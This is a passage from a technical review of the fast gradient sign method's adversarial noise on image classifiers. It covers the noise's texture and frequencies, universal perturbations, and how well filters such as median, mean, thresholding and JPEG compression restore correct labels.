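FGSM changed 99.7% of the pixels on CIFAR-10, about the same as on ImageNet, but only 56% on MNIST. Clipping is the likely reason, since it keeps black background pixels from getting darker and white pixels from getting brighter. If four fifths of an image's pixels are black and FGSM would darken half of them, 40% of the image stays unchanged. The other attacks that limit the maximum norm changed a similar share of the MNIST pixels, between 49% and 51%, which suggests that the low share is due to the images rather than to FGSM.

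The comparison with salt and pepper noise is also most natural on MNIST, and Osadchy and colleagues use an MNIST digit to illustrate FGSM noise. At a step of 0.3, the noise leaves many background pixels black and turns the rest dark grey, so the digit appears on a speckled background. Unlike salt and pepper noise, though, the specks cover far more than a scattered minority of the pixels and are far from white.

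### Why an enlarged noise picture looks speckled

Nobody can see a change of two brightness levels on a printed page, so authors amplify the noise before they show it, usually by printing −ε as black and +ε as white. The sign often flips from one pixel to the next, which produces a fine speckle. The speckle looks like salt and pepper because the amplification makes every pixel fully black or fully white.

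In a colour picture, the red, green and blue values each have their own sign, so each pixel of the noise can be one of eight colours. The well-known picture of the panda noise shows this coloured speckle at full strength, before the signs are multiplied by the step size.

The sign function is also much of the reason the noise looks stationary. The raw gradient is much stronger in some parts of a picture than in others, which is why Simonyan and colleagues could use gradients to see where a network found an object. FGSM discards these differences in strength, so apart from clipping, it changes every pixel by the same amount, whether the pixel shows empty sky or the object.

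The iterative method's noise is less uniform, because a pixel that steps one way and then back may finish short of the limit. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same maximum norm of 0.302, and the iterative noise had a Euclidean length of 4.758, compared with 5.905 for FGSM.

### What taking signs does to the texture

Neighbouring gradient values tend to be alike, so the signs in FGSM noise are not independent from pixel to pixel, and the noise does not have the texture of coin tosses. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports substantial correlation between gradient values at different pixels, measured on 100 MNIST digits and 50 ImageNet photographs.

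*Prior Convictions* (2018) tested the same property on 5,000 ImageNet images by dividing each gradient into square tiles and averaging the values within each tile. If the values were independent, the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the original would be about 1/*k* for tiles *k* pixels wide, or 0.25 for 4-by-4 tiles. The measured similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles. Both papers use this regularity to help black-box attackers, who must estimate the gradient from a limited number of queries.

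Taking signs weakens the correlation without removing it. Suppose that two neighbouring gradient values follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, with correlation *r*. The probability that they have the same sign is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The correlation between the signs is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ, which gives

correlation of signs = (2/π) × arcsin(*r*)

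| Correlation of gradient values | Correlation of signs | Neighbours with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 86% |

FGSM noise is therefore rougher than the gradient it comes from. If the gradient values follow a bell curve and are equally strong across the picture, the sign pattern is the sum of two uncorrelated parts. A scaled copy of the gradient makes up 64% of the energy (the sum of the squared values), and the sign function adds the other 36%. When neighbouring gradient values have a correlation of 0.5, neighbouring values in the added part have a correlation of only about 0.04, so that part is almost pure speckle. Real gradients do not follow bell curves exactly, but the sign function should still make the noise rougher.

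### Whether the noise is mainly high-frequency

A pattern's frequency is how rapidly it varies across the picture. Gradual shading has a low frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest a pixel grid can hold. Many researchers have assumed that adversarial noise is mainly high-frequency, and some have built defences on that assumption.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues measured the noise's frequencies directly in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). They ran PGD on a whole test set, kept the images that fooled the network and averaged the spectra of the noise. For an ordinarily trained network, the noise's energy was spread evenly over all frequencies, as it is in random noise. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than the images do, but high frequencies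 do not dominate it. For an adversarially trained network, the noise shifted towards low frequencies, and its spectrum resembled that of natural images.

Another of their experiments shows why a network's gradient contains fine patterns. They removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs until a person could see almost nothing in them, and networks trained on what remained still reached about 50% accuracy. Fine patterns help predict the label, so networks learn to use them in ordinary training.

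Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of adversarial noise depend on the dataset. They computed the gradient of the top score with respect to the perturbation and split it into frequencies. In ordinary networks, the gradient tended towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but was concentrated in the low to middle range on ImageNet and TinyImageNet. They attribute the assumption that adversarial noise is high-frequency to early defences such as blurring and JPEG compression, which had some success on CIFAR-10 and much less on larger images.

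Networks trained on different datasets rely on different frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. ImageNet networks depend much more than CIFAR-10 networks on the broad patterns that low frequencies carry, and an attacker can exploit that dependence.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Yin and colleagues analysed noise after applying the sign function. Maiya and colleagues mapped a gradient before that step, and they note that the sign function moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. FGSM noise on an ImageNet network should therefore contain more high frequencies than their maps show.

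Later work mostly supports the view that the noise has no single frequency distribution. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the distribution depends on the network's bias toward certain frequencies as well as on the dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) splits the spectrum more finely and finds significant noise in the upper part of the low-frequency bands, which a simple division into high and low would miss. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the noise from 20-step attacks and finds less reliance on high frequencies in a standard ImageNet model than in a CIFAR-10 one, which agrees with Maiya and colleagues.

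These studies used iterative attacks or raw gradients. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) includes a small test of one-step noise. It measures the ratio of squared differences between nearby pixels to squared pixel values, which fine-grained noise raises and smooth noise does not. At a step of 16/255, FGSM multiplied the ratio by 4.1 to 5.0, depending on the method used to calculate the differences. Twenty-step PGD with the same limit multiplied it by only 1.9 to 2.2, and a smooth wave of the same maximum size changed it by at most 1%.

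Corbino attributes the gap to FGSM changing every pixel by the full step, which the iterative attack does not always do. The difference also showed up almost evenly across the whole picture, which supports the claim that the noise is stationary. However, the test used only one photograph, of peppers, and one network. Corbino also says the noise is at "the highest possible spatial frequency", which would be true only of a checkerboard. Random signs spread the noise's energy over all frequencies, and correlation between the signs shifts more of it to low frequencies.

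An attack may not need the frequencies it normally uses. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD against vision-language models on 400 samples. The attack succeeded on 79.0% of them when restricted to low frequencies, 82.3% when restricted to high frequencies and 81.3% with no restriction. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) shifts noise towards low frequencies by altering a generative model's compressed representation of the picture. Attacks that alter pixels directly, including a many-step variant of FGSM, kept a broader range of high frequencies.

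*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on noise that protects photographs of faces from image generators, still repeats the old assumption that pixel-based optimisation concentrates noise in high-frequency bands. Its evidence is that JPEG compression removes more high-frequency energy than low-frequency energy. This is a property of JPEG and does not show how much of the noise was in each band before compression.

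### When every image gets the same noise

The claim that the noise depends little on the image is exactly right for a linear classifier with two classes. The gradient of its loss is the list of weights multiplied by a single number. That number varies with the picture, but its sign depends only on the correct label. Every picture of a 3 therefore gets the same pattern of pluses and minuses, and every picture of a 7 gets the opposite pattern. Only clipping makes the final noise differ between two pictures of the same digit. Goodfellow and colleagues show the pattern for their logistic regression, where it consists of the signs of the weights.

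A third class is enough to break this rule, even if the classifier is still linear. The earlier example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 weighted the two rivals' brackets by 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose brightening one pixel narrows the runner-up's gap at a rate of 1 and widens the third label's gap at a rate of 2. The weighted sum is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.15, so the attack brightens the pixel. For another picture of the same class, the rivals' probabilities might be swapped. The sum would then be 0.05 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.45, and the attack would darken the same pixel.

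In a deep network, the effective weights also change from picture to picture. Each picture activates a different set of ReLU units, and the active units determine how changing a pixel affects the scores. The network therefore behaves like a different linear classifier near each picture, so the attacker has to compute a new gradient for each one.

A small change to the image does not completely change the gradient, though. *Prior Convictions* followed many-step attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps. By the formula above, about 86% of the signs would stay the same. A harder test of how far the noise depends on the image is whether noise made for one photograph works on a different one.

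### Moving noise from one image to another

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point where it starts, and that noise made for one image should therefore work at least partly on others. Their experiments tested adversarial images on other networks, but did not test one image's noise on other images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) ran that test in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, using CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They computed an FGSM perturbation for one randomly chosen image, scaled it to various Euclidean lengths and added it to the ImageNet validation images. They did the same with a DeepFool perturbation, random noise and a perturbation designed to work on every image.

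They compared perturbations with a length of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, an average change of about five brightness levels per value. The specially designed perturbation changed the label of 85% of the images and random noise changed 10%. The borrowed FGSM noise did much worse than the designed perturbation. When Xu and colleagues computed FGSM noise separately for each photograph, a step of only two levels succeeded on 99% of them. They attacked a different network, so the figures are not directly comparable, but such a large gap would be unlikely if the noise barely depended on the image.

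Osadchy and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point. In their review of earlier attacks, they list FGSM among the techniques that compute "image-dependent" noise. This is compatible with their later statement only if that statement is about appearance. Enlarged FGSM noise looks like a similar speckle whatever photograph it came from, but which pixel values it raises or lowers and how it affects the classifier depend on the photograph.

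How well an ordinary filter removes noise depends on what the noise looks like, because the filter smooths out a certain kind of texture wherever it occurs, without comparing the image with a stored pattern. If FGSM noise were the same for every image, a defender could subtract that pattern instead of filtering.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build it up from a collection of images:

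1. Start with a perturbation of zero.
2. Add the current perturbation to the next image in the collection.
3. If the label does not change, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes the image to the classifier's boundary, and add it to the perturbation.
4. Shrink or clip the perturbation so that it stays within the chosen limit.
5. Continue through the collection, several times if necessary, until the perturbation changes the labels of enough images.

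They used 10,000 training images and let each value change by at most 10 levels out of 255. They then added the resulting patterns to the 50,000 validation images, which the procedure had not used. This changed 93.3% of CaffeNet's labels, 78.9% of GoogLeNet's and 84.0% of those of ResNet-152, a much deeper network. A pattern made from only 500 images changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The patterns also worked across networks. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks they tested.

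Such patterns can exist because the directions that fool a network on different images have something in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images and found that most lay close to a subspace with few dimensions. A random direction from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random direction in the full space. If the directions had nothing in common, even the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on a typical image. That noise is at least ten times as long as the universal perturbations the researchers needed.

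Goodfellow and colleagues are therefore partly right. Images do share adversarial directions, but a single FGSM step mixes these with a great deal that is specific to one image. Combining information from many images isolates the shared directions.

Between these two extremes are perturbations that work for one class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) makes one pattern per class, much as happens automatically with the two-class linear model. The patterns fooled ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random noise, and had a fooling rate of 87.5% on MNIST. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) goes further and makes its patterns from the network alone, without any images. When used on a different network, these patterns still changed about 41% of the labels on average.

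Universal noise also differs from FGSM noise in how it combines with the image. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores a network gives an image and a perturbation separately with the scores it gives the two combined. The study found that a universal perturbation has features strong enough to dominate the result, so the image acts like noise added to the perturbation. The noise in the 2014 panda example did not dominate in this way, since GoogLeNet gave the noise alone a different label from the combined image, with low confidence.

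## What filters do to the noise

A filter can defeat FGSM without removing the noise if it weakens the noise's effect enough for the correct label to score highest again. Filters differ greatly in how well they do this. The median filter, which Osadchy and colleagues used, removes salt-and-pepper noise well, but it should do worse than plain averaging against FGSM noise unless averaging damages the picture much more.

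### When a filter restores the label

The retained share is the fraction of the attack's effect on the score that survives the filter. Since the label flips only at a push-to-margin ratio above 1, a filter restores it when

retained share × push-to-margin ratio < 1

This condition ignores the filter's own damage. Blurring can remove details that the classifier needs, which shrinks the margin even on an unattacked picture. If the filter removes a fraction *d* of the margin, the product has to be below 1 − *d*. For example, a ratio of 2 and a retained share of 40% give a product of 0.8. The filter then restores the label if it leaves the margin intact, but fails if it halves the margin.

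The retained share is easy to calculate only in an idealised case, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The noise at each pixel is then independently +ε or −ε, whichever counts against the correct label. Real networks are not linear, and their gradients tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels, so the figures for this case can help compare filters but do not predict success rates.

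In this idealised case, the retained share is the Euclidean length of the filtered noise, as a fraction of its original length, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the filtered noise and the original pattern of signs. The cosine measures how well the two still match. A filter can reduce the retained share by shrinking the noise, by scrambling its pattern, or both.

### Averaging

A 3 by 3 mean filter replaces each pixel value with the average of the nine values in the window around it. After filtering, a pixel contains one ninth of its own noise and one ninth of the noise of each of its eight neighbours.

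A 3×3 mean filter replaces each pixel's noise with the average of its own noise and that of its eight neighbours. The pixel's own noise still has the harmful sign for that pixel's weight. The neighbours' noise has signs chosen for other weights, so it helps the attack at some pixels, hinders it at others, and cancels out over the whole picture. The filter therefore retains 1/9, or 11%, of the attack's effect. The noise shrinks only to a third of its original length, because the average of nine independent values of ±ε has a standard deviation of ε/3. Its match with the gradient also drops to a third, and the two factors multiply to 1/9.

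The same argument applies to any filter that takes a fixed weighted average, because the retained share is the weight the filter gives to a pixel's own value. A 5 by 5 mean keeps 1/25, or 4%. A common 3 by 3 Gaussian blur gives the centre pixel a weight of 1/4, so it keeps 25%.

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi et al., 2018) proves a similar result for a different filter. The filter rewrites the picture as a sum of *N* standard patterns, keeps the *K* strongest and discards the rest. For a linear classifier with independent random weights, the effect of a sign attack computed without taking the filter into account shrinks to about *K*/*N* of its unfiltered size. The proof assumes that the picture needs only *K* patterns and that the noise is too weak to change which ones are strongest.

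On a linear classifier that told pairs of MNIST digits apart, an attack with a step of 0.1 cut accuracy to 0.25%, and a filter that kept 2% of the patterns brought it back to 98.37%. This agrees with the theory, under which the attack would survive only if its push-to-margin ratio were above 50. An earlier test in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) used 3s and 7s and a step of 0.25. The filter raised accuracy from 0% to 97.31% on attacked digits and from 98.20% to 98.59% on unattacked ones. Digits suit this filter because a few patterns are enough to describe them.

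### The median filter

A median filter sorts the values in the window and keeps the middle one. If every pixel in a flat patch of a photograph has the value 120, FGSM noise of two brightness levels changes each pixel to either 122 or 118. In a nine-pixel window with five pixels at 122 and four at 118, the mean is 120.2, close to the original, but the median is 122.

On a flat patch, the median is thus either +ε or −ε, whichever is more common in the filter's window. The noise stays as strong as before, and the filter can only change which pixels go up and which go down.

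A pixel's own noise determines the majority sign only when its eight neighbours are split four against four. This happens in 70 of the 256 possible combinations, or 27% of the time. Otherwise, the neighbours determine the majority, and their signs are unrelated to the pixel's weight. The match with the gradient therefore falls to 27%, and the retained share falls to the same figure because the length of the noise does not change. For a 5 by 5 window, the figure is 16%.

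| Filter | Noise length left | Match with the gradient | Retained share | Restores the label up to a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 mean | 33% | 33% | 11% | 9 |
| 5 by 5 mean | 20% | 20% | 4% | 25 |
| 3 by 3 median, flat patch | 100% | 27% | 27% | 3.7 |
| 5 by 5 median, flat patch | 100% | 16% | 16% | 6.2 |

At a push-to-margin ratio of 2, both 3 by 3 filters succeed, with products of 0.22 for the mean and 0.55 for the median. At a ratio of 5, the mean still succeeds with 0.56, but the median fails with 1.37. Since the push grows with the step size ε while the loss is roughly linear, an attacker needs a smaller increase in ε to defeat the median filter than to defeat the mean filter.

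Real salt-and-pepper noise gives the opposite result. If it hits 10% of the pixels at random, fewer than 0.1% of 3 by 3 windows have five or more corrupted pixels. In the remaining windows, the median lies within the range of the clean pixels, so the median filter removes the noise almost completely. The mean does badly because one white pixel in a window of grey pixels at 120 raises the average by 15 levels. Xu and colleagues likewise recommend the median filter for sparse black and white pixels. The supposed resemblance to salt-and-pepper noise therefore cannot explain why a median filter works on FGSM images.

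The median's advantage over the mean is that it preserves edges. For example, a row of pixels crossing the edge of an object might have the values 50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200. Averaging in threes blurs the edge into 50, 50, 100, 150, 200, 200, while a median of three leaves it unchanged. If the classifier depends on sharp edges, averaging may reduce its margin much more than the median does. Suppose the mean destroys 80% of the margin and the median 30%. At a ratio of 2, the mean now fails because its product of 0.22 exceeds the remaining margin of 0.2, while the median succeeds because 0.55 is below 0.7. The median can therefore work better in practice, even though it removes less of the attack.

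The retained share also depends on the image content, and a flat patch is only one case. Where brightness changes steadily in a slanting direction, by more than 2ε from each value in the window to the next, the centre pixel has the middle value. The median filter then returns that pixel unchanged, so the retained share is 100%. In a rough texture where the values are in random order and far apart, the centre pixel has the middle value only one time in nine. The retained share is then 11%, as with the mean, but the filter also scrambles the texture.

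### Thresholding and colour depth

Thresholding sets pixel values below 0.5 to 0 and all others to 1. If a picture has only pure black and white pixels, any FGSM step below 0.5 leaves the black pixels under the threshold and the white pixels above it. Thresholding then restores the original picture exactly, so the retained share is zero and the push-to-margin ratio no longer matters.

MNIST digits come close to this ideal, although the edges of their strokes contain some grey. Xu and colleagues point out that a change of 0.30 cannot affect the filtered value of a pixel that started below 0.20 or at 0.80 and above. For a pixel in between, the filter can make the change larger. If FGSM raises a grey value from 0.35 to 0.65, the threshold makes the pixel white instead of black, so a change of 0.30 becomes a change of 1.

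Reducing the colour depth is the same operation with more output values. To reduce a picture to 4 bits per value, Xu and colleagues multiply each value on the 0 to 1 scale by 15, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 15. This leaves 16 possible values, spaced 17 brightness levels apart on the 0 to 255 scale.

Such coarse rounding erases a change of two levels in most pixels. But if the original values are spread evenly, two pixels in every 17 are close enough to a rounding boundary for the noise to push them across it. Each of those pixels then moves by 17 levels instead of two. The average shift is therefore still 2/17 × 17 = 2 levels, in the direction the attacker chose.

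The retained share is therefore 100%. Rounding reduces the noise's match with the gradient to 34%, but it also makes the noise 2.9 times as long, and the two effects cancel. The calculation works for any number of bits, including thresholding, which uses one. Thresholding succeeds on MNIST only because so few pixel values lie near the boundary. Pixel values in an ordinary photograph can lie anywhere, and Xu and colleagues found that 4-bit colour raised accuracy on FGSM photographs only from 1% to 5%.

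### JPEG compression

JPEG also rounds numbers, but it rounds the strengths of patterns in the picture instead of pixel values. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, describe the procedure:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values into one channel for brightness and two for colour differences.
2. Divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from uniform brightness to very fine ripples. The result is 64 coefficients, one for the strength of each pattern.
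4. Divide each coefficient by a rounding step from a table and round the result to a whole number.
5. Store the whole numbers compactly, with no further loss.

To display the picture, a program multiplies the whole numbers by their rounding steps and reverses the transform. Most of the loss comes from the rounding in step 4.

In its usual form, the cosine transform preserves Euclidean length, so independent noise of ±ε on the pixels becomes noise with a standard deviation of ε on each coefficient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, measured FGSM's noise and found it distributed almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. They also calculated that the noise can never change a coefficient by more than 8ε. It reaches that limit only if all 64 signs in a block match the coefficient's cosine pattern, which almost never happens when the signs are independent.

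How much noise JPEG removes depends on the rounding steps. The JPEG standard contains two example tables of these steps, one for brightness and one for colour. According to ISO/IEC's *Examples and guidelines* (1993), they come from experiments on human vision. The top row of the brightness table, as reproduced in *JPEG Still-Image Compression Standard*, is 16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61, from the lowest horizontal frequency to the highest. The colour steps go up to 99. According to a comment in *MJPEG quantization tables*, from the video program FFmpeg, the standard rates the quality as "good" with these values and "very good" with values half as large.

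Some coefficients are almost zero in the original picture, including most of those for fine patterns in smooth areas. Noise in these coefficients survives only if it exceeds half the rounding step. The next table gives the share of noise they retain in a greyscale picture, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

| Rounding step | FGSM step of 2 levels | FGSM step of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 100% |
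| 16 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 24 | under 0.1% | 78% |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 18% |
| 61 | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

When the noise is two levels, JPEG removes nearly all of it from these coefficients. At eight levels, it removes the noise only from the finest patterns. The second row still shows 99%, although rounding to multiples of 16 sets most noise of this size to zero, because about a third of the coefficients cross the boundary at 8 and round to 16 or beyond, which offsets the noise removed from the rest.

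Coefficients that contain a substantial part of the picture behave like the evenly spread pixel values in the colour-depth example. Once the standard deviation of the picture's values at a frequency reaches half the rounding step, about 99% of the attack's effect at that frequency remains, however small ε is. JPEG therefore resembles the filter that keeps the *K* strongest patterns. If a quarter of the coefficients vary this much and rounding sets the rest to zero, the retained share is about 25%, close to that of a 3 by 3 median.

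Liu and colleagues worked out when rounding is certain to remove the noise. The noise in a coefficient never exceeds 8ε, so a rounding step above 16ε always restores the original value, as long as that value was already a multiple of the step. The step must be more than 32 for ε = 2 and more than 128 for ε = 8, and 128 is above every value in the example tables.

The condition on the original value matters because rounding can otherwise amplify the noise. Suppose the rounding step is 33 and the original coefficient is 15, which rounds to 0. Noise of 2 raises it to 17, which rounds to 33, so the noise grows from 2 to 33. Liu and colleagues therefore propose compressing the picture twice with the same steps, once in the camera before an attacker can alter it and again just before classification. In their test of ordinary JPEG at a quality setting of 50 out of 100, 62% of the FGSM attacks still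 succeeded.

To limit the damage to the picture, Zhang and Gao compared the spread of the noise with that of the original picture at each frequency. They used a rounding step of 16 at frequencies where the picture dominates and 50 at the others. They got the 16 by applying the same rule to an attack of about one brightness level, and the 50 by searching for the strongest protection that lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point.

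They also left out the colour conversion. The two colour-difference channels have coefficients that vary much less than those of red, green and blue, so a large rounding step erases more of the picture's own information from them. With FGSM at ε = 0.008 and the same rounding steps for both versions, the conversion helped slightly at steps below 20. At larger steps, the version without it classified nearly twice as many attacked images correctly and was more accurate on ordinary ones.

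### From two peaks to one

A histogram of FGSM noise has two tall peaks, at −ε and +ε. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, a 2025 paper by Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, examines how JPEG compression changes similar noise, which artists can add to pictures to stop image generators from learning to copy them. This noise comes from many-step attacks with a maximum-norm limit, and most of its values also end up near the two extremes. After JPEG compression at a quality setting of 25, a histogram of the difference from the clean pictures had a single bell-shaped peak in the middle. This was true for all six kinds of noise tested.

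They conclude that compression replaces the carefully optimised noise with random errors. The histogram alone cannot establish this, because it shows how large the changes are but not where they occur. Averaging also turns two peaks into a bell shape, but a ninth of the attack's effect survives. Rounding errors would appear even in an unattacked picture, so part of the single peak has nothing to do with the attack.

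Their other results suggest that JPEG removes much but not all of the effect. They trained a generator to reproduce new objects and scored how closely its pictures resembled the originals. The score was 0.46 after training on clean pictures and 0.10 after training on pictures with one of the strongest perturbations. When they compressed the perturbed pictures before training, the score rose to 0.36.

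### Non-local means

For each small patch, non-local means searches a larger area for similar patches, adjacent or not, and replaces the original with their average, as Xu and colleagues explain. If the filter averaged ten equally weighted patches, including the original, only about 10% of the attack's effect would remain. Edges survive because the filter averages them with similar edges.

However, the noise can interfere with the search. Patches that were identical before the attack no longer match, and the filter gives less weight to patches that differ more. Xu and colleagues used 3 by 3 patches, an 11 by 11 search area and a filter strength of 4. On a flat grey area, the usual weighting formula with these settings gives a retained share of about 7% at ε = 2, but more than 80% at ε = 8, because the patches then differ so much that the filter hardly averages them.

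Photographs contain few perfectly flat areas, and detailed regions offer fewer good matches. Xu and colleagues found that, even at a step of two levels, non-local means raised accuracy on FGSM photographs only from 1% to 10%.

### When neighbouring gradients are alike

All these figures assume independent noise, but neighbouring gradient values in real networks are correlated. More direct evidence that smoothing leaves part of the noise behind comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), who note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that blurred perturbations often have substantial low-frequency components. They suggest that adversarial noise may look high-frequency only because people notice fine detail more easily.

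Correlation helps the attack survive averaging. If a pixel and its neighbours all need to become brighter to hurt the correct label, their noise has the same sign and averaging does not cancel it. For gradient values that follow a bell curve and have an average correlation *r* with their eight neighbours, a 3 by 3 mean has a retained share of

(1 + 8*r*)/9

The median filter's share rises too, because the noise on neighbouring pixels now tends to have the same sign as the noise on the centre pixel. The median figures below are for a flat patch in which every pair of the nine gradient values has the same correlation.

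| Correlation of gradient values | 3 by 3 mean | 3 by 3 median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 95% |

Even a weak correlation changes the earlier results. At a correlation of 0.2, the mean no longer restores the label at a push-to-margin ratio of 5, because the remaining push is 1.44 times the margin, and the median reaches its limit at a ratio of 2. At a correlation of 0.5, both filters fail at a ratio of 2. A larger window helps less than it would with independent noise, because it averages more noise of the same sign and blurs the picture further.

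JPEG also becomes less effective, because correlation moves noise from the fine patterns to the broad ones, where the rounding steps are small and the picture's own coefficients are large. Thresholding and colour-depth reduction treat each pixel separately, so correlation between pixels does not change the share of the noise they leave.

### Deep networks and learned denoisers

In a deep network, the noise can also change the weights that the linear calculation treats as fixed. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues split the effect of an attack on a ReLU network into two parts. The first is the usual weighted sum of the noise. The second comes from units that the noise switches on or off, which changes how the network responds to the picture itself.

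The retained share describes only the first part. It is a good approximation when few units switch, as in each step of an attack that takes many small steps. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that an attacker may sometimes do better by using the whole permitted change at once to switch many units. FGSM makes its whole change in one step, so the linear figures may be less reliable for it than for iterative attacks.

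The linear calculation can also underestimate a filter. For pictures only just past the classifier's boundary, it predicts that reducing colour depth will restore the label at most about half the time. But Xu and colleagues found that 4-bit colour raised accuracy from 10% to 84% on ImageNet pictures made with one version of the Euclidean Carlini–Wagner attack.

Learned denoisers, which are networks trained to recover the clean picture from an attacked one, show that the amount of noise left in a picture can be misleading. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) trained several on 210,000 attacked ImageNet pictures and tested them on a mixture of FGSM and four-step attacks made without regard to the denoiser.

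One of the denoisers learned to make the pixels as close as possible to the originals. At ε = 16, it cut the average pixel error by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. If the remaining noise still followed the gradient, about 38% of the attack's effect would have survived, enough to keep the label wrong at any push-to-margin ratio above 2.7. Liao and colleagues found that the remaining noise grew from layer to layer in the classifier, and by the last layers it disturbed the network almost as much as the unfiltered noise.

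A simpler denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error (0.0360) but reached 36.7% accuracy. It passed each picture through a narrow middle layer, which may have removed more of the harmful pattern along with the fine detail. It also removed useful detail, since accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

Liao and colleagues then trained a denoiser to match the classifier's scores for the clean picture instead of the picture's pixels. Accuracy at ε = 16 rose to 69.2%, although the filtered pictures contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser estimated the noise only roughly, but on average it subtracted more than the attack had added, whereas the pixel-based denoiser subtracted too little. In the linear approximation, subtracting too much makes the retained share negative, so the filter pushes the score back towards the correct label.

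The correction also worked for a different classifier. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised the accuracy of a separate ResNet on the same attacked pictures from 38.4% to 71.7%, almost as high as the 72.9% from a denoiser trained with the ResNet.

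## How often filtering restores the correct label

In published tests, the rate at which filtering restores the correct label after an FGSM attack ranges from 5% to 98%. Most of these tests date from 2016 and 2017 and used networks that are now outdated, but they are still the most direct tests of the claim that FGSM noise is easy to remove. The attackers in them are static, meaning that they compute the noise without accounting for the filter.

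### What the rates measure

The clearest measure is the restoration rate. Among pictures that a network labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, this is the share that the network labels correctly once they are filtered. Kurakin and colleagues call it the destruction rate because the filter destroys the attack.

Many papers instead give the accuracy on all filtered pictures, which can be much higher than the restoration rate because it also counts pictures that the network still labelled correctly after the attack. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly labelled MNIST digits with FGSM at a step of about 0.3, and their network still labelled 54 of them correctly. After a 3 by 3 median filter, it labelled 59 correctly, an accuracy of 59%. If the first 54 digits kept their labels, the filter restored the correct label for only 5 of the 46 mislabelled digits, a restoration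 rate of 11%.

The filter also damages the image itself, which limits both figures. On unattacked ImageNet photographs, the same filter lowered the accuracy of MobileNet, a small network often used on phones, from 69.7% to 62.1%. Even if the filter removed every trace of an attack, MobileNet would therefore mislabel at least 11% of the photographs it had originally labelled correctly.

The restoration rate also depends on whether the correct label must rank first or only in the top five. In one test, Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed FGSM images made with a step of 4 brightness levels. The correct label returned to first place for 32.4% of the images and to the top five for 91.2%. All the rates below are for first place.

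### Handwritten digits

On MNIST, thresholding nearly always restores the correct label. Osadchy and colleagues attacked 1,000 digits and then applied a threshold at the halfway point. This restored the label for 97.6% of the FGSM digits and 95% of those made with the slow optimisation method of 2013.

Xu and colleagues got a similar result with thresholding, which raised accuracy on their 100 attacked digits from 54% to 92%. It therefore restored the correct label for at least 83% of the digits that FGSM had caused the network to misclassify. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. On all 10,000 test digits, attacked with a step of 0.3, thresholding achieved 93.03% accuracy. A network trained on FGSM images with the same step reached 92.38%, but required much more computation.

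Thresholding becomes less reliable as the step approaches 0.5. At a step of 0.4, thresholding alone gave an accuracy of 87.60%, PGD training alone gave 14.84%, and the two together gave 94.21%.

Median filters did worse on digits, but the two groups' results differ on how much worse. Osadchy and colleagues restored 55.2% of their FGSM digits and 62.7% of their optimised ones with a 5 by 5 median. Xu and colleagues may have restored as few as 11% with a 3 by 3 median and 15% with a 2 by 2 median. The larger window is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, but the networks also differed.

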